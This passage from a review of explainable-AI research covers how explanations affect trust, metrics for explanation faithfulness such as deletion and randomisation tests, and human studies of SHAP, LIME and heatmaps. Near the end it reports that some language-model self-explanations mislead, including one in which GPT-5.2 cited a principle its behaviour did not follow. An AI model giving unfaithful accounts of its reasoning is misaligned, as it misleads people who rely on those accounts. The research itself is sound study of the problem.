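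With the text, the average rating for understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and the average rating for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding ratings rose for all seven plots, and rose more among people who seldom used explanation tools. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but the results for those 75 were similar. An earlier trial with 63 other people and an older language model, GPT-4o, produced similar gains.

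These ratings measure perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could read a plot more accurately. Almost all of the increase in trust went along with the increase in perceived understanding. People may have understood more and therefore trusted the model more, but Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the fluent text may have given them an illusion of understanding. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so some may not have read it closely.

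Some of the text could also have raised trust without explaining anything. The language model had instructions to mention any available improvements in accuracy. For the circuit board, participants read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the heatmap. This plot had one of the largest gains in trust, but the study didn't test the text without this claim, so the claim's effect is unknown.

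A more useful experiment for data scientists would add AI-written text to a plot with a planted fault, such as the spike at 38. Good text might explain that no real process would favour a single year of age. But readers might rate their understanding just as highly if the text wrongly attributed the spike to careers peaking at 38.

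## Do explanations help developers decide when to trust a model?

In the experiment with AI-written text, people trusted predictions more after reading a description of the explanation plot. This is an improvement only if the predictions deserved more trust. A developer deciding whether to approve a model needs to trust it only as much as its reliability warrants, and a tool that made every model look better would make that harder.

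### Trust in what?

Trusting a tool like SHAP or LIME means believing that its scores describe the model accurately, while trusting the model means believing that its predictions are good enough to act on. Trust in one can increase as trust in the other decreases. For example, someone who trusts LIME should distrust the newsgroup classifier, because LIME showed that the classifier relied on message headers.

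*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) also separates trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and from reliance, what the person does. People can rely on a system when they shouldn't (overtrust) or ignore it when it is right (disuse).

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes decision support, where users judge each recommendation, from tasks like autonomous driving, where they have to trust or reject the system as a whole. A developer who approves a model for release is also deciding whether to trust the whole system, since its individual predictions might go unreviewed later.

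Many studies simply ask whether an explanation raised people's trust. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that the answer is meaningless unless the researchers know how trustworthy the model is. Suppose people rate their trust in a good model and a faulty one on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Trust in the good model | Trust in the faulty model |
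|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Explanation tool A | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation tool B | 5 | 3 |

Tool A persuades people, while tool B helps them tell the good model from the faulty one. Researchers who tested only the good model would see trust rise by one point with either tool and might call both a success. If they tested only the faulty model, they would see that tool B reduced trust and might call it a failure.

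Miller therefore wants researchers to vary the quality of the model, for example by adding noise to one version. In one design he recommends, participants first learn about a better and a worse model with the help of explanations. They then choose which model should do each new task, without seeing its answer. If the explanations work, people pick the better model more often. Participants must also have something to lose from a bad choice, since trust involves accepting a risk. This design measures whether people rely on a model (demonstrated trust) rather than whether they say they trust it (perceived trust).

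### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire dates from 2000 and was designed for automated systems in general. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust. Researchers often reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12 into a single score.

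To test the questionnaire, Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch two videos, one of an AI system working well and one of a different system failing. In the failure videos, a self-driving car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and a chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. People reported much more trust in the systems that worked, so the questionnaire's scores do reflect quality when the differences are this obvious. But the answers fitted separate scales for trust and distrust better than a single scale, and even the two-scale version missed one of the study's targets for a good fit.

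A single average can hide a useful attitude. A developer who thinks a model usually works but watches closely for failures might answer 6 to all 12 statements, which averages 4.3 after reversing the distrust answers. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout gets almost the same score, 4.0, although a team would probably want the first developer's attitude.

Separate scores for trust and distrust would fix this, but they still wouldn't show whether the model deserved the rating, which predictions the person trusts, or how the person would use the model. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed their own trust scale for explainable AI and pointed out that people can be right to trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others. They found that existing scales treated trust as a fixed state to measure once, at the end of a study, and recommended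 measuring it repeatedly as people gain experience.

### Confident developers who missed the faults

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, reports three online surveys that compare what software developers want from explanations with what they get. The survey on demand had 212 participants, about half of them students. All 212 rated their interest in explanations for nine applications that use AI, such as navigation and shopping recommendations, and 116 also rated five that don't depend on AI, such as email and file management.

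Demand was high for all 14. People with little affinity for technology wanted explanations equally for conventional software and AI. Those with more affinity, especially computer scientists, wanted fewer explanations for conventional software but about as many as everyone else for AI, probably because their technical knowledge helps them work out what an email program is doing but not a trained model.

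Weber then gave 17 people a short introduction to LIME and SHAP, with examples, and asked them to judge the tools. Some were computer science students, and others worked in software, data science or research. On most questions, about as many people were positive as negative, but two-thirds saw no benefit from the tools in deciding how much to trust a model. None of the less experienced participants was convinced that the tools would help to find problems in a system they were building. Half of the experienced ones saw at least some benefit for this, and the rest were neutral.

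The two-thirds figure is based on participants' opinions of their own trust. People can't easily tell whether they trust a model the right amount, because they would have to know which predictions they had wrongly accepted. If SHAP had persuaded someone to trust a bad model, that person might sincerely report that it had helped. The participants were also judging from a brief demonstration, and two-thirds of 17 is only about 11 people.

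The remaining survey tested whether the tools helped people notice faults. Its 21 participants used LIME and SHAP to check a model of Californian house prices, with both the original data and a damaged version. Weber had damaged the data in two ways:

- In areas where the median house value was above $200,000, he replaced the median income in a quarter of the cases.
- He swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important.

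After the swap, the explanations showed latitude as very important and longitude as nearly irrelevant. This should look strange, because identifying a location takes both coordinates. The number of households also appeared to have a large effect on prices.

Participants gave high ratings to their understanding, the plausibility of the explanations and their confidence in the model. But only two people found one of the faults using SHAP, and only one found a fault using LIME. Kaur and colleagues had also seen data scientists miss faults while being highly confident.

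The result is weaker evidence against the tools than it seems. Fourteen of the 21 participants were students, and only five worked as developers or data scientists. Weber acknowledges that the tools were not built for debugging, but also notes that the examples were fairly simple. The paper describes no condition without a tool, so, like Kaur and colleagues' hands-on study, it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered participants.

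The survey varied the quality of the model, as Miller recommends, by including both intact and damaged data, so it could have shown whether people were less confident in the model trained on damaged data. But Weber reports only that the ratings were high overall and did not differ significantly between LIME and SHAP. If confidence was lower with the damaged data, the explanations may have helped people sense a problem they couldn't identify.

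### Can explanations improve calibration?

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of explanation on 196 people recruited online. Participants imagined they ran a company and had to choose a model to recognise handwritten digits. The task resembled a developer's decision because they judged whole models rather than single predictions, but most participants were not specialists.

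All participants first compared two models using accuracy figures alone. One scored 99% on test data and 80% on validation data, while the other scored 95% and 90%. Participants trusted the second model more, which the study counts as correct because the first might have reached 99% by memorising data. That standard is debatable because a test score normally comes from data the model hasn't seen in training.

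One hundred of the participants then compared two more models using Unsupervised DeepView, a method that shows where a model is uncertain. Its global part maps the whole dataset and marks each image as certain or uncertain, and its local part shows individual images with those labels. Both models had the same accuracy, but one had far fewer uncertain images, and those were badly written digits, while the other was uncertain about clearly written ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 (most) to 6 (least), giving the model with fewer uncertain images an average of 2.9 and the other 3.5.

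So the explanation led people towards the model that the researchers considered better, but it is less clear that people had good reasons for their choice. Of the 85 who described what they based it on, 36 went by the number of uncertain images and 29 by whether the labels on individual images made sense. Counting uncertain images could mislead people, because an overconfident model would have few of them. In this study both methods favoured the same model, so the people who only counted also got the right answer.

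The uncertainty maps had no clear advantage over plain numbers. People who saw the maps and the 96 who saw only accuracy figures did not differ detectably in their ratings of satisfaction with the explanation or of trust. People mistrusted the maps slightly more (p = 0.070). Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but the p-value is above their own threshold of 0.05. These ratings concern the explanation ("This explanation is misleading") and not the model, so they can't show which group judged the models better.

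*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows how difficult calibration is to measure. In it, 418 members of the British public judged an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the model. Participants' introductions to the system included good examples, bad examples, both, or none. One group saw both kinds of example and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

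The study measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's actual performance. Only the warning about the system's limitations affected calibration compared with the introduction that had no examples, and only on some of the performance measures. The effect did not appear in a 30-item trust questionnaire given at the end once the analysis allowed for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. Everyone saw the same explanations, so the study compared only the introductions and can't show whether the explanations helped.

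Participants also rated each prediction for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, and the three ratings were highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). If people treat trust and accuracy as the same question, researchers learn little more by asking both than by asking one.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Which of the five sets of cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was. But much of this could result from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70% whatever they saw, people would look perfectly calibrated when the system got 70% of their cases right and far too trusting when it got half of them right. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings, which suggests that people adjusted their trust only slightly.

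Other experiments have had better results, mostly when the explanation gave people something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching, in which people change their minds when they should, by 12%. It also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations improved reliance when they revealed where the AI might fail. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises similar experiments with language models. Explanations tended to make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations improved calibration mainly when people also saw how confident the model was.

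SHAP and LIME scores don't allow this kind of check by themselves. A reader can't verify from the loan application that income contributed 25 points, and would have to run the model again on altered inputs.

Letting people run such tests may change what they base their trust on. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first saw only attributions and could then use activation steering, which let them strengthen or weaken a concept inside the model and see how the prediction changed. With attributions alone, two people expressed strong trust, both because they found the explanations plausible and coherent. After steering, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. One still wanted accuracy figures for the full test set. Everyone used the methods in the same order, so some of the change could come from practice. The study recorded people's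 reasons for trusting the model, and better reasons don't guarantee that their trust matches its reliability.

### Must a developer understand a model to trust it?

Some researchers have concluded that explanation is the wrong way to build trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers from dozens of universities and companies, makes the most sweeping version of this argument. It claims that explaining a model's internal workings is neither necessary for trust nor inherently good for it.

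One argument that explanations aren't necessary is that people safely use other things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully knowing how it works, because clinical trials had shown that it worked. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific instruments such as microscopes. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) imagines an opaque military system that works as intended in every test under a wide range of conditions, and adds that people trust one another even though human minds are opaque too. A philosophical article, *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), accepts that some kinds of trust may require explanations but argues that those kinds aren't appropriate for AI.

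Some argue that an explanation isn't sufficient grounds for trusting a model because it can mislead. An explanation may be unfaithful to the model, and a user who believes it will then trust the model for the wrong reasons. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. In another study they cite, people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Even an accurate explanation may only show that the model is bad. Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, therefore reject the inference that a system is trustworthy because it is explainable.

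Evidence that people accept AI without explanations shows that they can trust it without them, but that trust may be misplaced. The acetaminophen example supports the stronger claim that trust can be justified without explanation, which is the claim that matters to a developer. Whether trust is justified then depends on how good the tests are. Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to verify and certify AI systems using standard tests, review panels and accuracy records, but they concede that experts have their own biases and could become a bottleneck.

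Testing can also miss important faults. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis prove that a reliable model and a compromised one can get identical results on every check of their predictions. These checks include accuracy, whether the stated probabilities match how often the model is right, and whether its ranges of likely answers contain the truth often enough. The two models can still behave very differently once in use.

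The newsgroup classifier shows how this can happen. A second classifier that reads the content of the posts could give exactly the same answers on the test set. Both would then get the same score on any measure computed from those answers, but the first would fail on posts without headers. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifiers need evidence about how a model reaches its decisions.

Their theorem doesn't show that SHAP or LIME can provide this evidence, since an unfaithful explanation might make both classifiers look as if they read the content. It also doesn't rule out better tests, such as removing the headers from the test posts. But someone has to suspect the headers first, and an explanation could help them do that.

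### Finding errors without gaining trust

Developers may therefore need explanations even if the explanations never increase trust. Visser and colleagues note that explanations can reveal wrong predictions as well as right ones, but that researchers have concentrated on encouraging people to use AI and neglected overtrust. When developers are looking for errors, a good explanation of a faulty model should reduce their trust in it.

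Afroogh and colleagues largely accept this. They criticize explanations meant to win the trust of end users, a group that explicitly excludes developers. They support using LIME, SHAP and similar methods to debug and improve models, as long as nobody presents the results as justifications for real-world decisions. But they warn that the two uses are hard to separate. Machine learning experts who find explanations useful for justifying predictions become more confident about releasing a model, whether or not the explanations are right, and the public then bears the consequences.

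Debugging is a more modest goal than trust, but at most three of Weber's 21 participants found an error when they used the tools to look for one. He suspects that experienced developers mainly use the tools to confirm problems they already believe exist. This helps if they are right, but it does little to reveal unexpected problems.

Developers may not be able to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that chose brain-scan protocols from written requests. Heatmaps marked the words that influenced it most, and deleting those words sharply reduced its accuracy, so they did matter to the model. But experts who reviewed the heatmaps found that the marked words were often generic and that clinically decisive ones were not marked. The model might have been relying on the wrong words, or the heatmaps might have left out other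 words that it also used. Retraining the model would make sense in the first case, and looking for a better explanation method in the second. Before doing either, a developer could delete only the clinically decisive words and see whether the model still chose the same protocol.

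## Measured explanation quality and its link to what users report

To compute a simple functional metric, researchers delete the words that a heatmap marks and measure how far the model's accuracy falls, as they did with the brain-scan requests. For other functional metrics, they retrain the model, scramble it, or compare the explanation with an answer they already know. Most of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had used no such metric, but researchers routinely use them to argue that a new explanation method is better than an old one. Most studies that compared these scores with how well people understand the model found little or no link, even though a better score ought to mean better understanding. People's ratings of their own understanding are also a poor guide to how well they do on a test.

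### Removing features

To calculate a deletion score, a program removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation scores highest, and runs the model again after each removal. Removing a feature means replacing its value with a baseline, such as zero for a number or grey for a pixel. If the features with the highest scores are the ones that matter most to the model, its output falls quickly.

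Suppose a model calculates $f = 3a + 2b + c$. Every input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so the output starts at 6.

| Features removed | Output, right order (a, b, c) | Output, reverse order (c, b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 5 |
| Two | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

The deletion score is the average of the three outputs, which is 1.33 in the right order and 2.67 in reverse, and a lower score is better. Researchers normally use the area under the curve of outputs, which works in much the same way. They also use insertion, which starts from the baseline and adds the features back, so a higher score is better.

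*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) notes that the Deletion metric depends only on the order of the features' scores, not their size. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for features A, B and C do as well as scores of 98, 1 and 0.5, although the second set would convince most users that B hardly mattered.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline for a is 1, perhaps because that is its average, removing a changes nothing. The order a, b, c then leaves 6, 4 and 3. The order b, c, a leaves 4, 3 and 3 and gets the better score, although the model has not changed. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that such tests favour explanation methods that use the same baseline internally.

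Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If grey patches cover a dog's head in a photograph, the score for "dog" may fall because the head mattered or because the classifier handles grey patches badly. To deal with this problem, researchers using remove-and-retrain remove the highest-scoring features from the examples, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. They then repeat this with more features removed. The new model has learned from data with gaps, so a sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the missing features held information the task needs.

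But remove-and-retrain can penalise a correct explanation. Kaur and colleagues' census data included education twice, once as a category and once as a number. Suppose the original model used only the category, and an explanation correctly gave it a high score. A model retrained without the category could use the number instead and lose no accuracy, making the explanation look wrong. The user wanted to know about the original model, but the test measures what information the data contain. It also needs far more computing than deletion because each step trains another model.

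### Scrambling the model or knowing the answer

A model randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on the model. Researchers compute an explanation, replace the numbers the model has learned with random ones, and compute the explanation again. A heatmap that looks the same both times can't describe what the model learned, and may only be showing the outlines of objects in the photograph. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a proposal for documenting heatmap methods, lists this as one way to test whether a method responds to differences between models.

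Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explanation that always ranked the features of $f = 3a + 2b + c$ backwards would also change when someone scrambled the weights 3, 2 and 1, so it would pass the test despite getting the worst possible deletion score. The result also depends on how researchers compare the two heatmaps. With gradient times input, a bright object on a black background may stay visible in the heatmap even if the gradients have changed completely.

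When researchers know which part of the input should matter, they can measure how much of the explanation falls on it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) created such a case by giving reviews random labels, then changing every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles could then predict the label, and a model learned to do this with over 97% accuracy. The model's attention scores, which some people treat as explanations, gave the articles 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

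Researchers often use an easier version in which the known answer is a box someone has drawn around the object in a photograph. In the pointing game, a heatmap counts as correct if its brightest point falls inside the box. This test assumes the model uses the object. Colin and colleagues worked with a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the snow would fail the pointing game but could score well on the deletion test, since covering the snow would change the prediction.

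Deletion and overlap tests can conflict even when researchers know exactly how the data arose. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a model that has to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, where $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$. The best model adds the two features, which cancels out $X_2$ and leaves $Y$. If $Y$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 2, then $X_1$ is −1 and the model correctly returns 1. Replacing $X_2$ with 0 changes the output to −1, so an explanation that marks $X_2$ as important would pass a deletion test, but it would fail a test that accepts only features related to $Y$.

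In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. But blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. LIME and SHAP can both give age a score as a result. The score accurately describes the model's calculation, but a doctor might conclude that age affects the risk of the disease. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state which question an explanation should answer before they test whether it is correct.

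In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that researchers calculated the same kinds of metric in inconsistent ways, which could substantially change the measured faithfulness. One method may therefore outrank another only because of how researchers set up the test. The scores could also be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps.

### Do higher scores help people?

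Only about 20% of projects that evaluate explanation methods involve people, according to a review that Rong and colleagues cite. Some studies have collected both functional scores and human results for the same methods, which shows whether the two are correlated.

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three image tasks. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the classifier's output for new pictures shown without heatmaps. In the husky and wolf task, people who had studied without heatmaps were right 62.9% of the time by the third round. Those who had studied heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the last layers of a neural network, were right 84.1% of the time. Some methods also helped people learn how a classifier told two families of leaves apart, but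 none helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Deletion scores didn't predict which methods would help. In the two tasks where heatmaps were useful, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. Both kinds of fox have ears, and highlighting an ear doesn't show whether its shape, size or colour decided the prediction. If this is right, a more faithful heatmap of the same kind wouldn't have helped in the fox task.

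Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. They correlated participants' accuracy with three measures of how well the heatmaps overlapped hand-drawn boxes. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday objects. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for another heatmap method on both kinds of picture.

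These correlations came only from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They show that better overlap hardly affected people's willingness to accept a correct label, but can't show whether it helped them catch the classifier's mistakes.

The same study also tested heatmaps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. On everyday objects, including pictures that the classifier got wrong, the group with these heatmaps was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the group with Grad-CAM and 72.4% for the group with no heatmap. Scrambling the classifier would not change the program's heatmaps, so they would fail a randomisation test completely, yet people did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM. People did better (76.1%) when they saw three similar pictures from the training data.

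Nguyen and colleagues repeated the task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, who are closer to the practitioners in the surveys. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Similar pictures also did better in the larger study, but these groups are too small to give a reliable estimate of the gap.

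The link may be weak partly because metrics are calculated from an explanation's numbers, while people see a picture of them. Two heatmaps that rank every pixel identically get the same deletion score, even if one shows a single bright spot and the other a broad haze. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) argues that overlap metrics are probably good substitutes for human judgement when a heatmap clearly does or doesn't match the object. In ambiguous cases, people's judgement may depend on how the heatmap is drawn, which these metrics don't measure.

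Perfect faithfulness may not be enough either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested people on models that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. One was a linear model, and during their training some participants saw words highlighted using its coefficients, the actual weights in its calculation. In later tests without highlights, these participants correctly predicted the model's classification 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had never seen highlights.

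The coefficients did help when participants edited reviews to make the model less confident in its verdict. During training, people with highlights reversed the verdict on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for people without them. In the tests, their edits lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for those trained without highlights. They had learned which words mattered, but not how to add up the words' weights across a whole review. A study that used only forward simulation would have missed this benefit, so a weak link between faithfulness and understanding may partly reflect the choice of test.

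### Making explanations wrong by a known amount

When researchers compare Grad-CAM with another method, the heatmaps differ in colour, detail and spread as well as in faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided these differences in appearance in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only how correct an explanation was. Earlier experiments compared right explanations with plainly wrong ones, and mostly measured how well people did a task with an AI's help.

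The 200 participants looked at a jagged line and predicted whether an AI would label it class A or class B, though there was no real AI. A computer program generated each line as a series of random steps over 200 time points, then added a 30-point-wide peak (class A) or valley (class B) anywhere on the line. The random steps also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one, but the heatmap did not show which class to choose.

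Baer and colleagues centred the heatmap on the added peak or valley for one group and shifted it sideways for the other three, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region covered the right place. They also added the same kind of noise to every heatmap to make it resemble real XAI output. Each person had 20 training trials, with the AI's label revealed after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. The heatmaps remained visible throughout.

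| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Correct predictions in the test | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% explanation correctness than at 100%, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. At 85%, the estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so slightly wrong explanations might reduce accuracy substantially or not at all.

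Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55% explanation correctness, a difference that was not statistically significant. Baer and colleagues could also rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which would mean two extra errors in 20 trials. They interpret this as a threshold below which worse explanations do little further harm. But people in the 70% group were only 4.4 points above guessing. A fall of 10 points would have put the 55% group well below guessing, so the experiment could hardly have detected further harm. On an easier task, accuracy might decline steadily as correctness falls.

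Fully correct explanations helped some people a great deal and others hardly at all. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others stayed near chance. The group's average of 69% therefore combines very different levels of understanding. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers in the 100% group, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to respond to a shape without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, another 23 people described only the heatmap, not the line underneath.

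Baer and colleagues recruited university graduates in the UK and US through Prolific, not XAI practitioners, though about a third (66) said they had a technical background. Data scientists might work out the rule more often, and at work they could also draw on what they know about the data, which this task deliberately prevented. Every group received explanations, so it is unclear whether the 55% correct explanations were worse than none. Correctness meant overlap with a known answer, so the percentages don't translate into deletion scores for a tool such as SHAP.

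### What people said they understood

After the test, participants rated five statements about the explanations, including one about understanding how the AI worked. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed or strongly agreed that they understood. The share was 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct. Ratings fell as the explanations got worse, so participants had some sense of their quality. But more than a third of the people in the two lowest groups still said they understood the AI, even though their groups predicted its decisions little better than a coin toss.

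The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy in the test (0.24 at most). People who said they understood the explanations also tended to rate them as helpful and complete. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general impression of the explanation, and asking several such questions adds little information about what someone can do.

The correlation between ratings and accuracy was weak overall but differed between groups. With fully correct explanations, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, while most in the other groups were close to zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings may be informative only when explanations are right, but luck is a simpler explanation for the results in the two lowest groups. If everyone guesses on 20 trials, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in accuracy. The actual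 standard deviations were 13.1 points at 70% correctness and 12.5 at 55%, so most of the differences between people were probably luck, which no rating could have tracked. The 85% group provides stronger evidence because its accuracy varied much more (a standard deviation of 17.9 points), which suggests real differences in ability, yet most of its ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

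*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a similar problem with confidence. In its experiment, 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Baer and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods using functional metrics, tests of understanding and people's own ratings. The best method depended on which measure was used.

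### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Predicting a model's output is a different task from using the model well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both with the same kind of material. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

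In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about plates of food. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained itself with similar plates or with ingredient lists, and 62% preferred to use the AI that showed similar plates. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and its explanations. This time, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted the AI more when it used them.

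People preferred ingredient lists, but these were less useful than similar plates when the AI made a mistake. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered 48% correctly with ingredient lists and 63% with similar plates. On questions it got right, their accuracy was about the same (81% and 78%). A designer who went by people's preferences would have chosen the explanation that helped them catch fewer errors, and one who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in accuracy.

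Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when they judge the food themselves, they can glance at the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. An ingredient list takes more thought to check than a row of pictures, but it may make the AI look more competent to someone who doesn't check it. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, though they didn't measure effort directly in the decision task.

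Eight of the 11 people who did the decision task while thinking aloud preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely. If so, the data scientists who did well with SHAP in Naqvi and colleagues' study, who also thought aloud, may have read the plots more carefully than they would in their usual work.

Baer and colleagues' experiment provides limited evidence about everyday use because it made people concentrate on the explanation. A practitioner in a hurry might ignore correct and incorrect heatmaps alike.

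### When language models explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of these explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset. In 2026, researchers turned to simulation tests, which measure whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict the model's next answer.

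Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

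$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations would have reduced the error rate from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model being explained. They also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to about 43% for diabetes.

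About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit these explanations. A language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run proves little. Mayne and colleagues tested the effect of this variation by running two models repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 77.8% because the answers varied. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of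 the shortfall.

The gains also don't depend much on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, predictions improved almost as much. The GPT-5 family showed the largest difference, with a gain of 31.7% from other models' explanations and 35.9% from its own. Another model could therefore have supplied most of the useful information from the question and the answer.

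*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations written by models with feature attributions. Three smaller models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini tried to predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Giving GPT-5 mini a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answers by 18 to 24 percentage points. Giving it the sentence with the highest attribution score raised the share by 10 to 17 points, but giving it the most important words made almost no difference. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points.

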